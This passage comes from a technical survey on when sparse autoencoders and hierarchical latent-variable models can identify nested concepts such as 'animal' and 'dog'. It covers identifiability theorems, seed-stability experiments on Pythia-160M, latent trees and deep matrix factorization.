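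The RIP would exclude such dictionaries, but one cannot check it for every set of atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for sets that the data produce. Under their approximate RIP, the inequality must hold for all codes supported on S ∪ S′, where S and S′ are the supports of two randomly drawn inputs. To estimate how far a dictionary is from satisfying it, they average the squared differences between 1 and the eigenvalues of DₛᵀDₛ, where Dₛ contains the atoms in one such set. This average is low when the atoms are close to orthogonal, but a low average does not guarantee that δ is below one, because a few nearly dependent atoms in a set of 80 may raise it only slightly.

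Their main theorem states that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes under these main assumptions:

- Both reconstruct every input to within an error ε.
- Both satisfy the approximate RIP at some level δ < 1.
- The supports are sufficiently rich. For each atom, there is a positive probability that two random inputs have that atom, and no other, in common. Any two atoms must also occur on inputs whose supports do not overlap.
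- The codes are sufficiently diverse, meaning that the k coefficients on each observed support vary in all k directions.

The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's. Inputs with the same support lie close to a flat k-dimensional patch. If both SAEs reconstruct well, each patch of the first must nearly coincide with a patch of the second. When two patches of the first SAE share only atom i, the approximate RIP keeps the rest of the two patches well apart, so the matching patches of the second SAE must also share exactly one atom, and it must point in nearly the same direction as atom i. It follows from this matching of atoms that the codes match too.

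The resulting error in each atom is at most 2ρ, where

ρ = (1 + 2/α) · 2√k · ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)),  α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

and ζ measures the diversity of the codes. The errors in both atoms and codes shrink to zero in proportion to ε. While formalizing the proof in the proof checker Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original diversity assumption was too weak, and they replaced it with a stronger one.

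The theorem applies only if ρ ≤ √(1 − δ)/4. With k = 40 and activation vectors of length one, this requires ε to be below about 0.007, even if the atoms are orthogonal and the codes are as diverse as possible. Nelson and colleagues' standard TopK SAE for Pythia-160M has a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.41. So the theorem identifies which properties favour agreement, but it provides no guarantee for this SAE.

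### A child concept violates sufficient richness

Suppose an SAE uses nested coding, so that "animal" is active whenever "dog" is. Any two inputs that contain "dog" then also share "animal", so their supports can never have only "dog" in common, and the theorem's first requirement fails. The requirement of non-overlapping supports also fails, but the Lean proof shows that the theorem holds without it. The proof does need the first requirement to isolate an atom. Two patches for dog inputs share at least the plane spanned by "animal" and "dog", and the proof provides no way to pick out a direction within that plane.

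The theorem then does not establish whether the two dictionaries agree. A different assumption might still determine the child's atom, but something must replace the richness assumption. Mixing a little of the parent's atom into the child's and lowering the parent's coefficient to match gives a second SAE with the same reconstructions and the same number of active atoms. Once the new atom is rescaled to unit length, both SAEs can satisfy all the other assumptions and still have different atoms for "dog".

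The parent is easier to identify than its children. The proof matches atoms one at a time, so it still covers "animal" if some input about a dog and some input about a cat have only "animal" in common. This agrees with the earlier three-input example, where the data determined the parent's direction but not the children's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot separate two concepts that always occur together. The problem is less severe when the child implies the parent but not the reverse, because some inputs then contain the parent without the child.

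As in NMF, rare exceptions can make the child concept identifiable too, because an input with "dog" but not "animal" may have only "dog" in common with an ordinary dog input. But the theorem requires both SAEs to reconstruct the exceptions accurately.

Richness is also a property of the SAE's own codes, and absorption can make it easier to satisfy. If the "animal" atom does not activate on dogs, two dog inputs may share only the absorbed "dog" atom. If the other assumptions hold, the theorem would then guarantee that independent runs learn the same absorbed atom, even if the network uses nested coding.

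### Agreement on synthetic and real activations

The experiments compare four SAE designs. TopK allows only positive coefficients, while AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. The third design, iSAE, adds a penalty based on the approximate RIP. The fourth, iSAE-ME, also replaces the usual one-step encoder with one that refines its code in five steps.

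Nelson and colleagues trained each design several times with different random seeds. All SAEs had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. The synthetic data came from a known dictionary of the same size with random, unrelated atoms. For Pythia-160M, they trained on layer 12 activations from 512 million tokens, with k = 40. To compare two runs, they matched atoms one-to-one so that the total cosine similarity was highest. Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine of the matched atoms. Support overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs on the same input, divided by the number active in either.

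| Data | Design | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Support overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

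On synthetic data, iSAE-ME agreed almost perfectly across runs even though its typical error of about 0.03 was above the theorem's limit, so the bound is conservative. On Pythia, its support overlap fell to 0.375, slightly below the 0.398 of standard TopK. With 40 active atoms per run, an overlap of 0.375 means two runs share about 22 atoms on a typical input. The design with the best reconstruction had the least stable codes.

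These results don show whether hierarchy caused this drop. Every set of 40 atoms was equally likely in the synthetic data, so the data satisfied the richness assumption by construction, whereas real concepts imply one another. But real activations also differ from the synthetic ones in many other ways, and the fit was much worse. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization difficulty is the main cause and that the dictionaries may also be too small. When they made the synthetic atoms cluster together, the support overlap of iSAE-ME fell only to 0.873, but those data did not contain nested concepts either. A simulation with nested supports would test the effect of hierarchy more directly.

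To separate the effect of the dictionary from that of the encoder, Nelson and colleagues computed new codes for the trained dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that adds one atom at a time. For AbsTopK on synthetic data, this raised the support overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder. On Pythia, it lowered the overlap for every design. The penalty raised the overlap of the recomputed codes on Pythia from 0.398 with AbsTopK to 0.472 with iSAE, but the overlap of the SAE's own codes fell from 0.631 to 0.526. On activations from the image model DINOv2, the overlap of the SAE's own codes rose from 0.524 to 0.585.

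### Two seed studies that seem to disagree

Two earlier studies measured different things and give very different impressions of how much the random seed matters. Paulo and Belrose found that two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their atoms, and they reported 30% for Llama 3 8B. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency is achievable and report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M.

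| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of atoms that pass a test | Average absolute cosine of matched atoms |
| Vectors compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Test | Same partner in both matchings, both cosines at least 0.7 | None |
| Activations | Sixth MLP | Residual stream, layer 8 |
| Number of atoms | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Result | 42% | 0.80 |

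The average cosine can be 0.80 even when far fewer than 80% of the atoms recur. If 42% of the matched pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest had 0.67, the average would be 0.80, but only 42% would pass the test. Nelson and colleagues found a similar contrast within one set of SAEs on Pythia, where standard TopK had a dictionary similarity of 0.813 but a support overlap of 0.398.

The choice of measure probably does not explain the whole difference between the results. In Song and colleagues' data, about 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so their dictionaries may really have been more alike. They chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and their dictionaries were half as large; Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs with an ℓ₁ penalty more stable than TopK on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues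 found TopK more stable on Pythia. Song and colleagues note that their standard SAE had many rarely active atoms, which lower an average over all atoms.

Atoms that were active more often were more consistent. In the TopK SAE, the average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest atoms and 0.96 for the most frequent. Under activation implication, a child is never active more often than its parent, so this pattern suggests that the lower levels of a hierarchy will usually be less stable than the upper ones.

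Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency, based on Hillar and Sommer's theorem. They argue that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary if both reconstruct perfectly and can recover any code with k active atoms from its reconstruction. The argument also requires the data to contain every support in the theorem's collection. Hierarchical data cannot contain all of them, even with unlimited samples.

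Their simulations show that consistency can track recovery when the concepts are unrelated. With 16 true atoms in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, and an SAE of the right size, TopK matched the true atoms with an average cosine of 0.97, and agreement between runs rose to about the same level. When the SAE had 160 atoms for 80 true ones, similarity to the true atoms was still 0.95, but similarity between runs was only 0.77, because the extra atoms gave each run several good ways to represent the same concept. Low agreement can therefore come from an oversized dictionary or from a failure to find the true atoms.

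More training data can also raise agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched atoms rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, while reconstruction was close to the reference with much less than the full data. The paper also proves that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same atoms as the data grow. This theorem assumes identifiability, so it does not guarantee convergence for a nested pair.

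For such a pair, agreement between subspaces may be a better measure than agreement between atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dictionary in 32 dimensions with 80 generic atoms and 20 atoms confined to a single plane. In every run, their SAEs recovered the generic atoms almost perfectly but not the planar ones, although the learned versions of the planar atoms spanned similar subspaces across runs. The planar atoms fail the spark condition because any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent. A nested pair is ambiguous for a different reason, but the substitution also keeps the child's atom in one plane, the one spanned by parent and child. Two runs could therefore learn different "dog" atoms but the same plane containing "animal" and "dog".

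## Generative models whose concept hierarchy can be identified

The theorems about sparse dictionaries treat concepts as an unstructured list, so a hierarchy affects them only when it violates an assumption. Other researchers start with a generative model, which describes how a hierarchy of hidden concepts produces the data, and ask when the data determine that hierarchy. Several of these models have uniqueness theorems, and a few of the theorems allow one concept to imply another, but their assumptions are restrictive in other ways.

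### Latent trees

In a latent tree model, we observe the leaves of a tree, and the inner nodes are hidden variables that explain the correlations between the leaves. Biologists use such models to reconstruct how living species descend from unknown ancestors. For concepts, suppose we score texts for four words, and two hidden topics lie behind the scores:

```
bark  --0.8--\             /--0.8-- purr
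              dog --0.5-- cat
leash --0.8--/             \--0.8-- whiskers
```

The numbers are correlations between neighbours. If the relations are linear, the correlation between two leaves is the product of the correlations along the path between them, as Zwiernik explains in *Latent tree models* (2017). Relations between binary or jointly Gaussian variables are always linear. The siblings "bark" and "leash" have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so do "purr" and "whiskers". Every other pair of leaves has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

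We can recover the grouping from these correlations alone. There are three ways to split the words into two pairs, and for each we multiply the correlations within the pairs:

| Pairs | Product |
|---|---|
| bark and leash; purr and whiskers | 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41 |
| bark and purr; leash and whiskers | 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10 |
| bark and whiskers; leash and purr | 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10 |

The true siblings have the largest product. The ratio of the smaller products to the largest is exactly 0.25. This ratio is the square of the correlation between the hidden topics, so the correlation is 0.5 or −0.5.

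Comparing products identifies the right pairs even when comparing raw correlations would not. If "bark" and "purr" each had a correlation of 0.9 with their topics and the other two words had 0.3, "bark" would have a correlation of 0.41 with "purr" but only 0.27 with its sibling "leash". The product would still be larger for the true pairs, at about 0.073, than for the other two splits, at about 0.018 each.

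*Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2010) extends this to large trees. It converts each correlation ρ into a distance −log|ρ|, so that distances add up along a path. Two leaves are siblings if the difference between their distances to a third leaf is the same whichever third leaf we choose, because both paths continue from the same hidden node. "Bark" and "leash" are siblings, since the difference is 0 for both "purr" and "whiskers", but "bark" and "purr" are not, since the difference is −0.69 for "leash" and 0.69 for "whiskers". The algorithm gives each group of siblings a hidden parent, computes the distances from that parent, and repeats this one level up.

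Judea Pearl showed in 1988 that the tree is unique if every hidden variable has at least three neighbours and neighbouring variables are neither independent nor perfectly dependent. Choi and colleagues add that all variables must have the same number of states. Otherwise, a single hidden variable with 2ᵐ states could reproduce any distribution of m binary leaves, and no tree would be needed to explain it.

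Activation implication is compatible with all of these conditions. In the earlier example, where half of all inputs contain an animal and half of those contain a dog, the two concepts have a correlation of 0.58, which is neither zero nor one. A chain from "animal" through "dog" to "poodle" also satisfies the product rule exactly, although it makes several combinations impossible.

Siblings that exclude each other cause the difficulty, as they did in tree-dependent component analysis. Suppose every input contains exactly one of four species, each equally often. Every pair of species then has a correlation of −1/3, so all three products are 1/9 and the method cannot choose a grouping. No latent tree fits these data, because ρ₁₂ρ₁₃/ρ₂₃ must be the square of an edge correlation for any three leaves, and here it is −1/3. The method could group dogs with cats only if some inputs mentioned both.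 A latent tree therefore describes which concepts tend to occur together, and this can differ from a taxonomy.

Each leaf must also depend on only one hidden neighbour. Neurons are poor candidates because each usually responds to many concepts. SAE coefficients are more plausible leaves, but absorption would change their correlations and therefore the recovered tree.

### The root is not identifiable

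Nothing in the pet example determines the direction of the arrow between "dog" and "cat". Since P(dog)P(cat | dog) = P(cat)P(dog | cat), making either topic the root gives the same distribution of words. Likewise, any inner node of any latent tree can be made the root without changing the distribution of the observed variables. *Latent Tree Analysis* (2016) and *Latent Tree Models for Hierarchical Topic Detection* (2016) both conclude that the directions of the edges cannot be determined from data.

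A person would probably draw this hierarchy differently, with "pet" above both topics. That node can't be identified from the data either, because it would have only two neighbours. Its correlations with "dog" and "cat" only have to multiply to 0.5, so 0.5 and 1, 0.625 and 0.8, or 0.71 and 0.71 would all fit equally well, and so would a model without the node. Adding a third topic, "hamster", with its own words would give "pet" a third neighbour and make it identifiable, but it still couldn't be identified as the root.

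Biologists locate the root of an evolutionary tree by including an outgroup, a species they already know to be outside the group they are studying. The root lies on the branch leading to the outgroup. One could treat "vehicle" as an outgroup for "pet", but this means supplying part of the taxonomy in advance.

Even when the directions of the causal arrows are ambiguous, the data can still reveal that one concept's activation implies another's. For binary variables with nonzero correlations, the data determine the joint distribution of two neighbouring hidden variables, up to swapping the names of their states. If the state "dog but not animal" has probability zero, we can see that one concept implies the other. However, "every dog is an animal" is equivalent to "everything that is not an animal is not a dog", so we must know which state of each variable means that the concept is present before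 we can call one concept the parent. Nonnegative coefficients would identify that state.

### Discrete concepts behind continuous data

Latent tree methods assume the leaves are observed, but a network provides only activation vectors, so the leaves must be recovered too. Kong and colleagues prove a theorem that covers recovering both the leaves and the hierarchy above them. In their model, x = g(d, c), where d contains discrete low-level concepts and c contains continuous properties such as lighting and angle. Higher-level concepts z influence x only through d.

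The first step is to recover the joint state of the low-level concepts. As lighting and angle vary, each joint state produces a sheet of possible values of x. Because the function g is invertible and the range of c is closed and connected, each sheet is unbroken and no two sheets meet, so with unlimited data one can tell which sheet an input lies on. It is less safe to assume that the sheets never meet for activations than for images. If the strength of "dog" can fall gradually to zero, the sheet of inputs with a faint dog touches the sheet of inputs without one.

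The next step is to split the joint state into separate concepts. Four sheets could come from two binary concepts or from one concept with four values. The theorem distinguishes these cases by which observed variables each concept affects, and requires that no concept's set of variables lie inside another's. For example, a dog's ears and eyes affect different pixels. The requirement is similar to the support-containment condition in NMF, but it concerns the entries of x instead of the inputs. If every atom has a nonzero effect on every neuron, all the sets are equal and the condition fails.

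The last step builds the hierarchy with a test based on nonnegative rank, which is the smallest number of atoms that NMF needs to fit a table exactly. In the pet example with binary words and topics, we can make a 4-by-4 table of probabilities whose rows are the joint states of "bark" and "leash" and whose columns are those of "purr" and "whiskers". The rows and columns are independent once we know the state of "dog", so the table is a sum of two simple products and has nonnegative rank 2. If we instead put "bark" and "purr" in the rows and the other two words in the columns, we need to know both topics to make the rows and columns independent. The two topics have four joint states, so the nonnegative rank is 4. In general, the theorem equates the nonnegative rank with the smallest number of joint states of any set of variables that separates the two groups. Computing nonnegative rank takes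 a lot of computation, so Kong and colleagues use the ordinary matrix rank in practice.

To assemble the answers into a unique graph, they need several conditions on its shape:

- Each hidden concept has enough children with no other parents. For a binary concept, these children need at least three joint states, and so do its other neighbours.
- No hidden concept belongs to a triangle. "Animal" cannot influence "poodle" both directly and through "dog".
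- If two groups of hidden concepts share effects, the graph must contain enough other variables to reveal this.
- Every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from a numerical coincidence.

Even then, the theorem recovers the graph only up to Markov equivalence, so it cannot distinguish graphs that imply the same independences. The recovered graph also merges some redundant hidden variables. Changing the root of a tree gives a Markov equivalent graph, so the root is still ambiguous. The direction of arrows can be identified where two otherwise unconnected causes share an effect.

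The theorem requires every joint state of all the concepts to occur, which rules out strict activation implication. Rare exceptions to the implication for one pair of concepts are therefore not enough. With thirty binary concepts, over a billion combinations would have to occur. Treating "animal" as a higher concept does not avoid the requirement, because it covers all levels. If the network also adds a separate "animal" direction to x, then "animal" belongs among the low-level concepts and must also satisfy their conditions.

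In simulations with known graphs, the method's F1 scores were between 0.93 and 0.98 on nine graphs with continuous data, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for an earlier method that cannot represent higher-level concepts. On seven purely discrete graphs, some of which violated the conditions, the method scored between 0.73 and 1.

Kong and colleagues also applied the idea to a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. Adding "dog" to the prompt changed the picture properly only at the first step, whereas adding "wide eyes" still worked at step 5. They concluded that "dog" is the higher concept. When they then changed the description of the dog, its eyes changed but the branches of a nearby tree did not. These observations are consistent with a hierarchy, but they chose the concepts themselves, so the experiment does not show that the concepts can be recovered from data.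 They state that their theorem gives no guarantee for diffusion models.

*Bayesian Pyramids* (Gu and Dunson, 2021) obtains the direction of the arrows by assuming layers. A single discrete variable sits at the top, each layer below has more variables, and arrows run only from one layer to the next. Kong and colleagues report that this theory requires each hidden variable to have at least three children of its own. The observed data must be discrete, so the theory can't be applied directly to activations. Nested coding also conflicts with the layers, because "animal" contributes its own direction to x, an effect that skips the "dog" layer.

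### Higher concepts as effects of lower ones

In the models described so far, a general concept influences more specific ones. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, reverse this direction by treating the higher concept as a function of its components. They use a selection model, which assumes that we see only combinations of components for which the higher concept takes an acceptable value. For example, a bicycle's wheels, frame and handlebars must fit together. If "bicycle" merely caused each part to appear independently, the model could generate wheels detached from the frame.

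Selection creates dependence between components that do not influence each other. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are independent and each is present with probability ½. If we discard every input with a dog but no animal, the other three combinations have probability ⅓ each. "Dog" now appears only with "animal", so activation implication holds without exception, although neither concept causes the other. We cannot tell from this pair's distribution alone whether the dependence comes from selection or from either concept causing the other.

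The theory rests on causal minimality, the principle that the true model is the simplest one that explains the data. This is an assumption, and its consequences depend on what one counts. In the three-input example, counting active coefficients favoured absorption, while counting nonzero dictionary entries favoured nested coding. For images, Kong and colleagues count the connections between levels. Their theorem has four main conditions:

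- At each level, the concepts together with independent noise correspond smoothly and one-to-one to the images.
- The distribution of each level given the one above has a smooth density.
- Each higher concept takes enough different values, and these affect its components in linearly independent ways.
- For each component, there is a group of higher concepts that have only that component in common.

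The theorem applies to a learned model that reproduces the data exactly and uses no more components for any concept than the true model does. Each variable in such a model is an invertible function of exactly one true concept, a result called component-wise identification. A learned "wheel" variable might have the values 1, 8 and 27 where the true one has 1, 2 and 3, but "frame" would not be mixed into it.

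The proof identifies concepts from the top level down. The text paired with each image acts as an auxiliary variable, as in nonlinear ICA, and makes it possible to identify the group of concepts that each text variable affects. Intersecting these groups isolates single concepts. For example, if one group contains "wheel" and "frame" and another contains "wheel" and "door", their intersection is "wheel". The recovered concepts then serve as auxiliary variables for the next level down.

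The fourth condition is the singleton intersection property from sparse dictionary learning, applied in another setting, and nested components violate it for the same reason. In Kong and colleagues' example, a learner fuses "knight" and "horse" into one concept if they always occur together. Coefficients that are exactly zero on most inputs also have no smooth density.

For text, concepts are treated as discrete, and the conditions concern the number of states instead of the number of connections. A higher concept must have fewer states than its components have jointly, and some of its conceivable values must never occur. Any two of its states must also give different probabilities for the rest of the text. The proof starts from the words and merges combinations that give the same probabilities for everything else.

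This rule does not naturally produce a taxonomy. It keeps "dog" and "cat" apart because they predict different words, with "barked" more likely near "dog". The result would resemble a variable for species more than a binary concept "animal". "Dog" and "cat" would merge only if every word that depends on the species were itself a component of "animal".

### Experiments on diffusion and language models

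Kong and colleagues trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at three noise levels, then linked the SAEs' atoms with a standard causal discovery algorithm, which infers causal arrows from patterns of statistical independence. In one resulting graph, an atom from the noisiest level covers a cat's whole face, one from the middle level covers the centre of the face, and two from the least noisy level cover the eyes and the mouth.

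Two measurements support this ordering. The most active atom influenced 53% of the image at the noisiest level, compared with 30% at the middle level and 27% at the least noisy. Switching off the top atom also changed the image more at the noisiest level, with an average perceptual difference of 0.220 against 0.002. However, noise hides fine detail, so coarse features should appear at noisy steps whether or not the theorem's conditions hold. The researchers also assigned levels by noise before they drew any arrows.

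The atoms were useful for editing. Suppressing those related to nudity reduced detected nudity from 17.8% to 0.25% on one benchmark, the lowest rate among the methods compared, with little effect on ordinary images. The method had the lowest rate on two of the four benchmarks. Successful editing shows that an atom has the intended effect, but it is weak evidence of component-wise identification, because adding the absorbed atom "animal plus dog" could produce a dog just as well as adding separate "animal" and "dog" atoms.

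An ablation of the sparsity constraint bears more directly on the theory. Without the constraint, the graph was dense and hard to interpret, and with too strong a constraint, it lost links needed to explain the image. Kong and colleagues judged this from the graphs and recommend a moderate constraint, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer the graph that looks best. The theorem also limits how many components each concept has, while the SAE limits how many atoms are active on each input, so an SAE could satisfy its own limit and still have atoms with many connections to the next level.

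The language-model experiment used existing SAEs for the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-2b-it. The researchers divided each text into three parts by position and treated later tokens as higher levels, because the model has processed more context by then. In their example graph, an atom for pronouns and references to people in the middle of a text leads to two later atoms, one for a humorous tone and one for the role of a dog. This is a plausible account of how a text builds up, but the researchers assigned levels by position, and a dog's role in a joke is not a broader category that includes pronouns.

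These experiments show that the method finds useful features at several scales, but they have no known hierarchy to compare with the result and don't measure whether the third and fourth conditions hold. A simulation that breaks one condition at a time would test the theorem more directly.

### Varied datasets, classes and interventions

Additional kinds of data can replace some assumptions about the hierarchy. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, use datasets that someone has filtered by concept. They assume that x = f(z) for an unknown invertible function f, and that each concept of interest is a linear function a · z of the hidden representation. Filtering for concept strength b, with Gaussian error of variance σ², changes the log-density by

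−(a · z − b)² / (2σ²) + constant.

Comparing a filtered dataset with the unfiltered one cancels the effect of f, as in auxiliary-variable ICA, and leaves equations for the concept values. Typically, n + 2 sufficiently varied datasets, including the unfiltered one, are enough to recover n concepts. Recovering five concepts from a 1,000-dimensional representation would take about seven datasets, compared with about a thousand for the whole representation.

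This approach suits hierarchies unusually well. The concepts can depend on each other in any way in the unfiltered data, as long as z has a density, which allows a graded version of activation implication. For "animal" and "dog", one could use an unfiltered dataset, one filtered by "animal", one filtered by "dog", and one filtered by both at different strengths. Filtering for dogs also selects animals, but this does not matter because the theorem requires only that, for any two concepts, some dataset has been filtered by the first and not the second.

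This method requires supervision because someone must do the filtering. Researchers need not tell the algorithm which concepts they filtered by, but the filter defines the concept. If the "animal" filter responds more strongly to dogs than to other animals, the method recovers a concept with the same bias. The result also concerns concept values, not atoms, so it does not determine which direction the network adds for a dog.

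In simulations with two to four concepts, the recovered values correlated with the true ones at 0.86 to 0.98 on average. Rajendran and colleagues also steered the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model towards truthful answers, raising its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 29.5%. That experiment assumes that the model already represents truthfulness linearly, so it illustrates the framework but doesn't test identifiability.

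Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, use class labels instead. For example, the classes "shark" and "turtle" share the concept "ocean", while "predator" is specific to the shark and "shell" to the turtle. They prove that comparing two classes separates the concepts unique to each class from all the concepts of the other. To recover every class-related concept individually, they need structural diversity, which means that each concept has a group of classes in which exactly one class has that concept and the remaining classes together cover all the other concepts.

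A parent concept such as "animal" fails this test because every class with "dog" also has "animal", so no group of classes without "animal" can cover "dog". The child concept "dog" can pass, because a class for cats covers "animal" without "dog". Comparing dogs with cats therefore gives a value for "dog" that does not depend on "animal", but the learned value for "animal" may still depend partly on "dog".

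The earlier results, in which the parent was easier to recover, concerned atoms, so this result does not contradict them. The substitution by Peng and colleagues explains both. It changes the child's atom and the parent's coefficient but leaves the parent's atom and the child's coefficient unchanged. Class comparisons concern the coefficients, so they identify the child.

Zheng and colleagues also assume that concepts vary independently within each class and that their densities are positive, so their theorem does not allow strict implication between coefficients. Their method recovered concepts more accurately in simulations that met the conditions than in simulations that did not. On image datasets, it found interpretable factors such as the sleeve length of a pullover, but these datasets had no ground-truth concepts to compare them with.

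Interventions can reveal causal direction, which filtering and labelling do not reveal in general. They can therefore help locate the root of a hierarchy when the original data cannot. Rajendran and colleagues note that most recent theorems in causal representation learning, the field that tries to recover hidden causes from data, rely on interventions. In the earlier example, half of all inputs contain an animal and half of those contain a dog. If we keep only the inputs without dogs, a third of them contain an animal. If we instead prevented dogs from appearing, half the inputs would still contain an animal if "animal" influences "dog", but only a third would if "dog" influences "animal".

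Researchers cannot intervene on the process that produced a web corpus. The nearest substitute is editing texts, but replacing "dog" with "animal" assumes that the parent concept remains when the child is removed. Researchers can also intervene inside the network by subtracting a "dog" atom at one layer and observing "animal" at a later one. This tests how the network uses the concepts, but it requires a candidate atom. If that atom encodes "animal plus dog", subtracting it also removes the parent, and "animal" will wrongly seem to depend on "dog".

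### How the models compare

| Model | Main assumptions | What the data determine | Could activations meet the assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent tree of Choi and colleagues | Known leaves; one path between any two variables; at least three neighbours for each hidden variable | The tree without its root | Doubtful. Nesting is allowed, but exclusive siblings break the tree |
| Discrete hierarchy of Kong and colleagues | Every joint state occurs; separate sheets; distinct sets of affected entries; enough children | Low-level concepts, and the graph up to Markov equivalence | Not under strict implication |
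| Layered model in *Bayesian Pyramids* | Discrete data; arrows only between adjacent layers; at least three children of its own for each hidden variable | The layered graph | Not directly. Activations are continuous, and a parent with its own atom skips a layer |
| Selection model for images by Kong and colleagues | Smooth densities; varied effects; components that intersections can isolate | Each concept, up to an invertible change of scale | Doubtful with exact zeros or nested components |
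| Selection model for text by Kong and colleagues | Fewer states at higher levels; every state makes different predictions | Each discrete concept, up to renaming its states | The theorem applies to words, and its link to activations is informal |
| Filtered datasets of Rajendran and colleagues | About n + 2 varied datasets; Gaussian filtering; linear concepts with a density | Values of the chosen concepts, up to scale and shift | Plausible for a few graded concepts if someone can filter reliably |
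| Class comparisons of Zheng and colleagues | Varied classes; independence within each class; positive densities | Concepts that some comparison isolates | Possibly for children, but the parent may remain mixed with them |
| Interventions on concepts | A way to change one concept without directly changing others | Causal direction, in addition to structure | Possible inside a network, given a correct candidate atom |

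## Factorizing repeatedly to build a hierarchy

A simpler way to obtain a hierarchy is to factorize the activations, factorize the result again, and treat each step as a level. Leplat and colleagues apply this method to an aerial image of a Walmart in Texas. The first step finds six materials, including grass, trees, roof tops and road, and the second merges them into vegetation and everything else. But the method returns as many levels as the researcher requests, whatever the data, so getting levels is never evidence of a hierarchy.

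### Two middle levels for the same data

The literature on deep matrix factorization usually writes W for a dictionary and H for codes. The first step is an ordinary factorization, X = W₁H₁. The second factorizes the codes, H₁ = W₂H₂, which gives

X = W₁W₂H₂.

The columns of W₁ are the lower-level atoms. Each column of W₂ lists how much of each lower-level atom goes into one upper-level atom, so the upper-level atoms are the columns of W₁W₂. The matrix H₂ holds their coefficients on each input. *Deep Matrix Factorizations* (De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert, 2020) points out that replacing W₁ with W₁Q and W₂ with Q⁻¹W₂ leaves W₁W₂ unchanged for any invertible Q. This is the same ambiguity as in x = Dz, but between levels, and it remains even if we know the upper-level atoms and their codes exactly.

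Nonnegativity does not remove it. Suppose four neurons respond to dogs, wolves, house cats and lions, in that order, and the upper-level atom "animal" is (1, 1, 1, 1). Then

```
1     1 0             1 0
1  =  1 0  ·  1   =   0 1  ·  1
1     0 1     1       1 0     1
1     0 1             0 1
```

The middle level on the left has canines and felines, and the one on the right has pets and wild animals. Both versions of W₁ have four zeros and det(W₁ᵀW₁) = 4, so neither sparsity nor minimum volume distinguishes them. No matrix Q converts one version into the other, because "pets" is not a combination of "canines" and "felines". The ambiguity therefore includes more than the choice of Q whenever the upper level has fewer atoms than the lower one.

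Inputs that contain only a dog would help, but X would then no longer equal W₁W₂H₂ exactly. Exact equality limits the rank of X to the number of upper-level atoms, so the data contain no variation within an upper-level concept. *A Consistent and Flexible Framework for Deep Matrix Factorizations* (De Handschutter and Gillis, 2022) shows that the overall error ‖X − W₁W₂H₂‖² does little to constrain the lower level, because any solution can be exchanged for one with the same error whose lower level repeats the upper-level atoms and fills the remaining columns with zeros. In the example, W₁ would have the columns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0).

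They propose scoring each level separately. Their version factorizes the dictionary instead of the codes, so that lower-level atoms are mixtures of upper-level ones, and one of their two loss functions is

‖X − W₁H₁‖² + λ‖W₁ − W₂H₂‖².

The first term makes the lower level fit the data. Leplat and colleagues found that rescaling the factors can shrink the second term without improving the fit. For example, dividing W₁ and W₂ by 100 and multiplying H₁ by 100 leaves the first term unchanged but makes the second 10,000 times smaller. The method therefore also has to fix the scale of the factors.

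The upper level can remain ambiguous even when the scale is fixed and the lower level is known. Suppose the lower-level atoms are four orthogonal unit vectors for dogs, wolves, house cats and lions. Summarizing them by canines and felines leaves a squared error of 2 out of a total of 4. Summarizing them by pets and wild animals, or keeping "dog" and "wolf" and ignoring the other two, leaves the same error. No pair of upper-level atoms gives a smaller error. One grouping can fit the data better than another only if some pairs of lower-level atoms are already more closely related than others.

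### Conditions for a unique hierarchy

De Handschutter and colleagues suggest applying the single-layer conditions at each step. If W₁ and H₁ are both sufficiently scattered, the first step has a unique solution, and if W₂ and H₂ are also sufficiently scattered, the second step does too.

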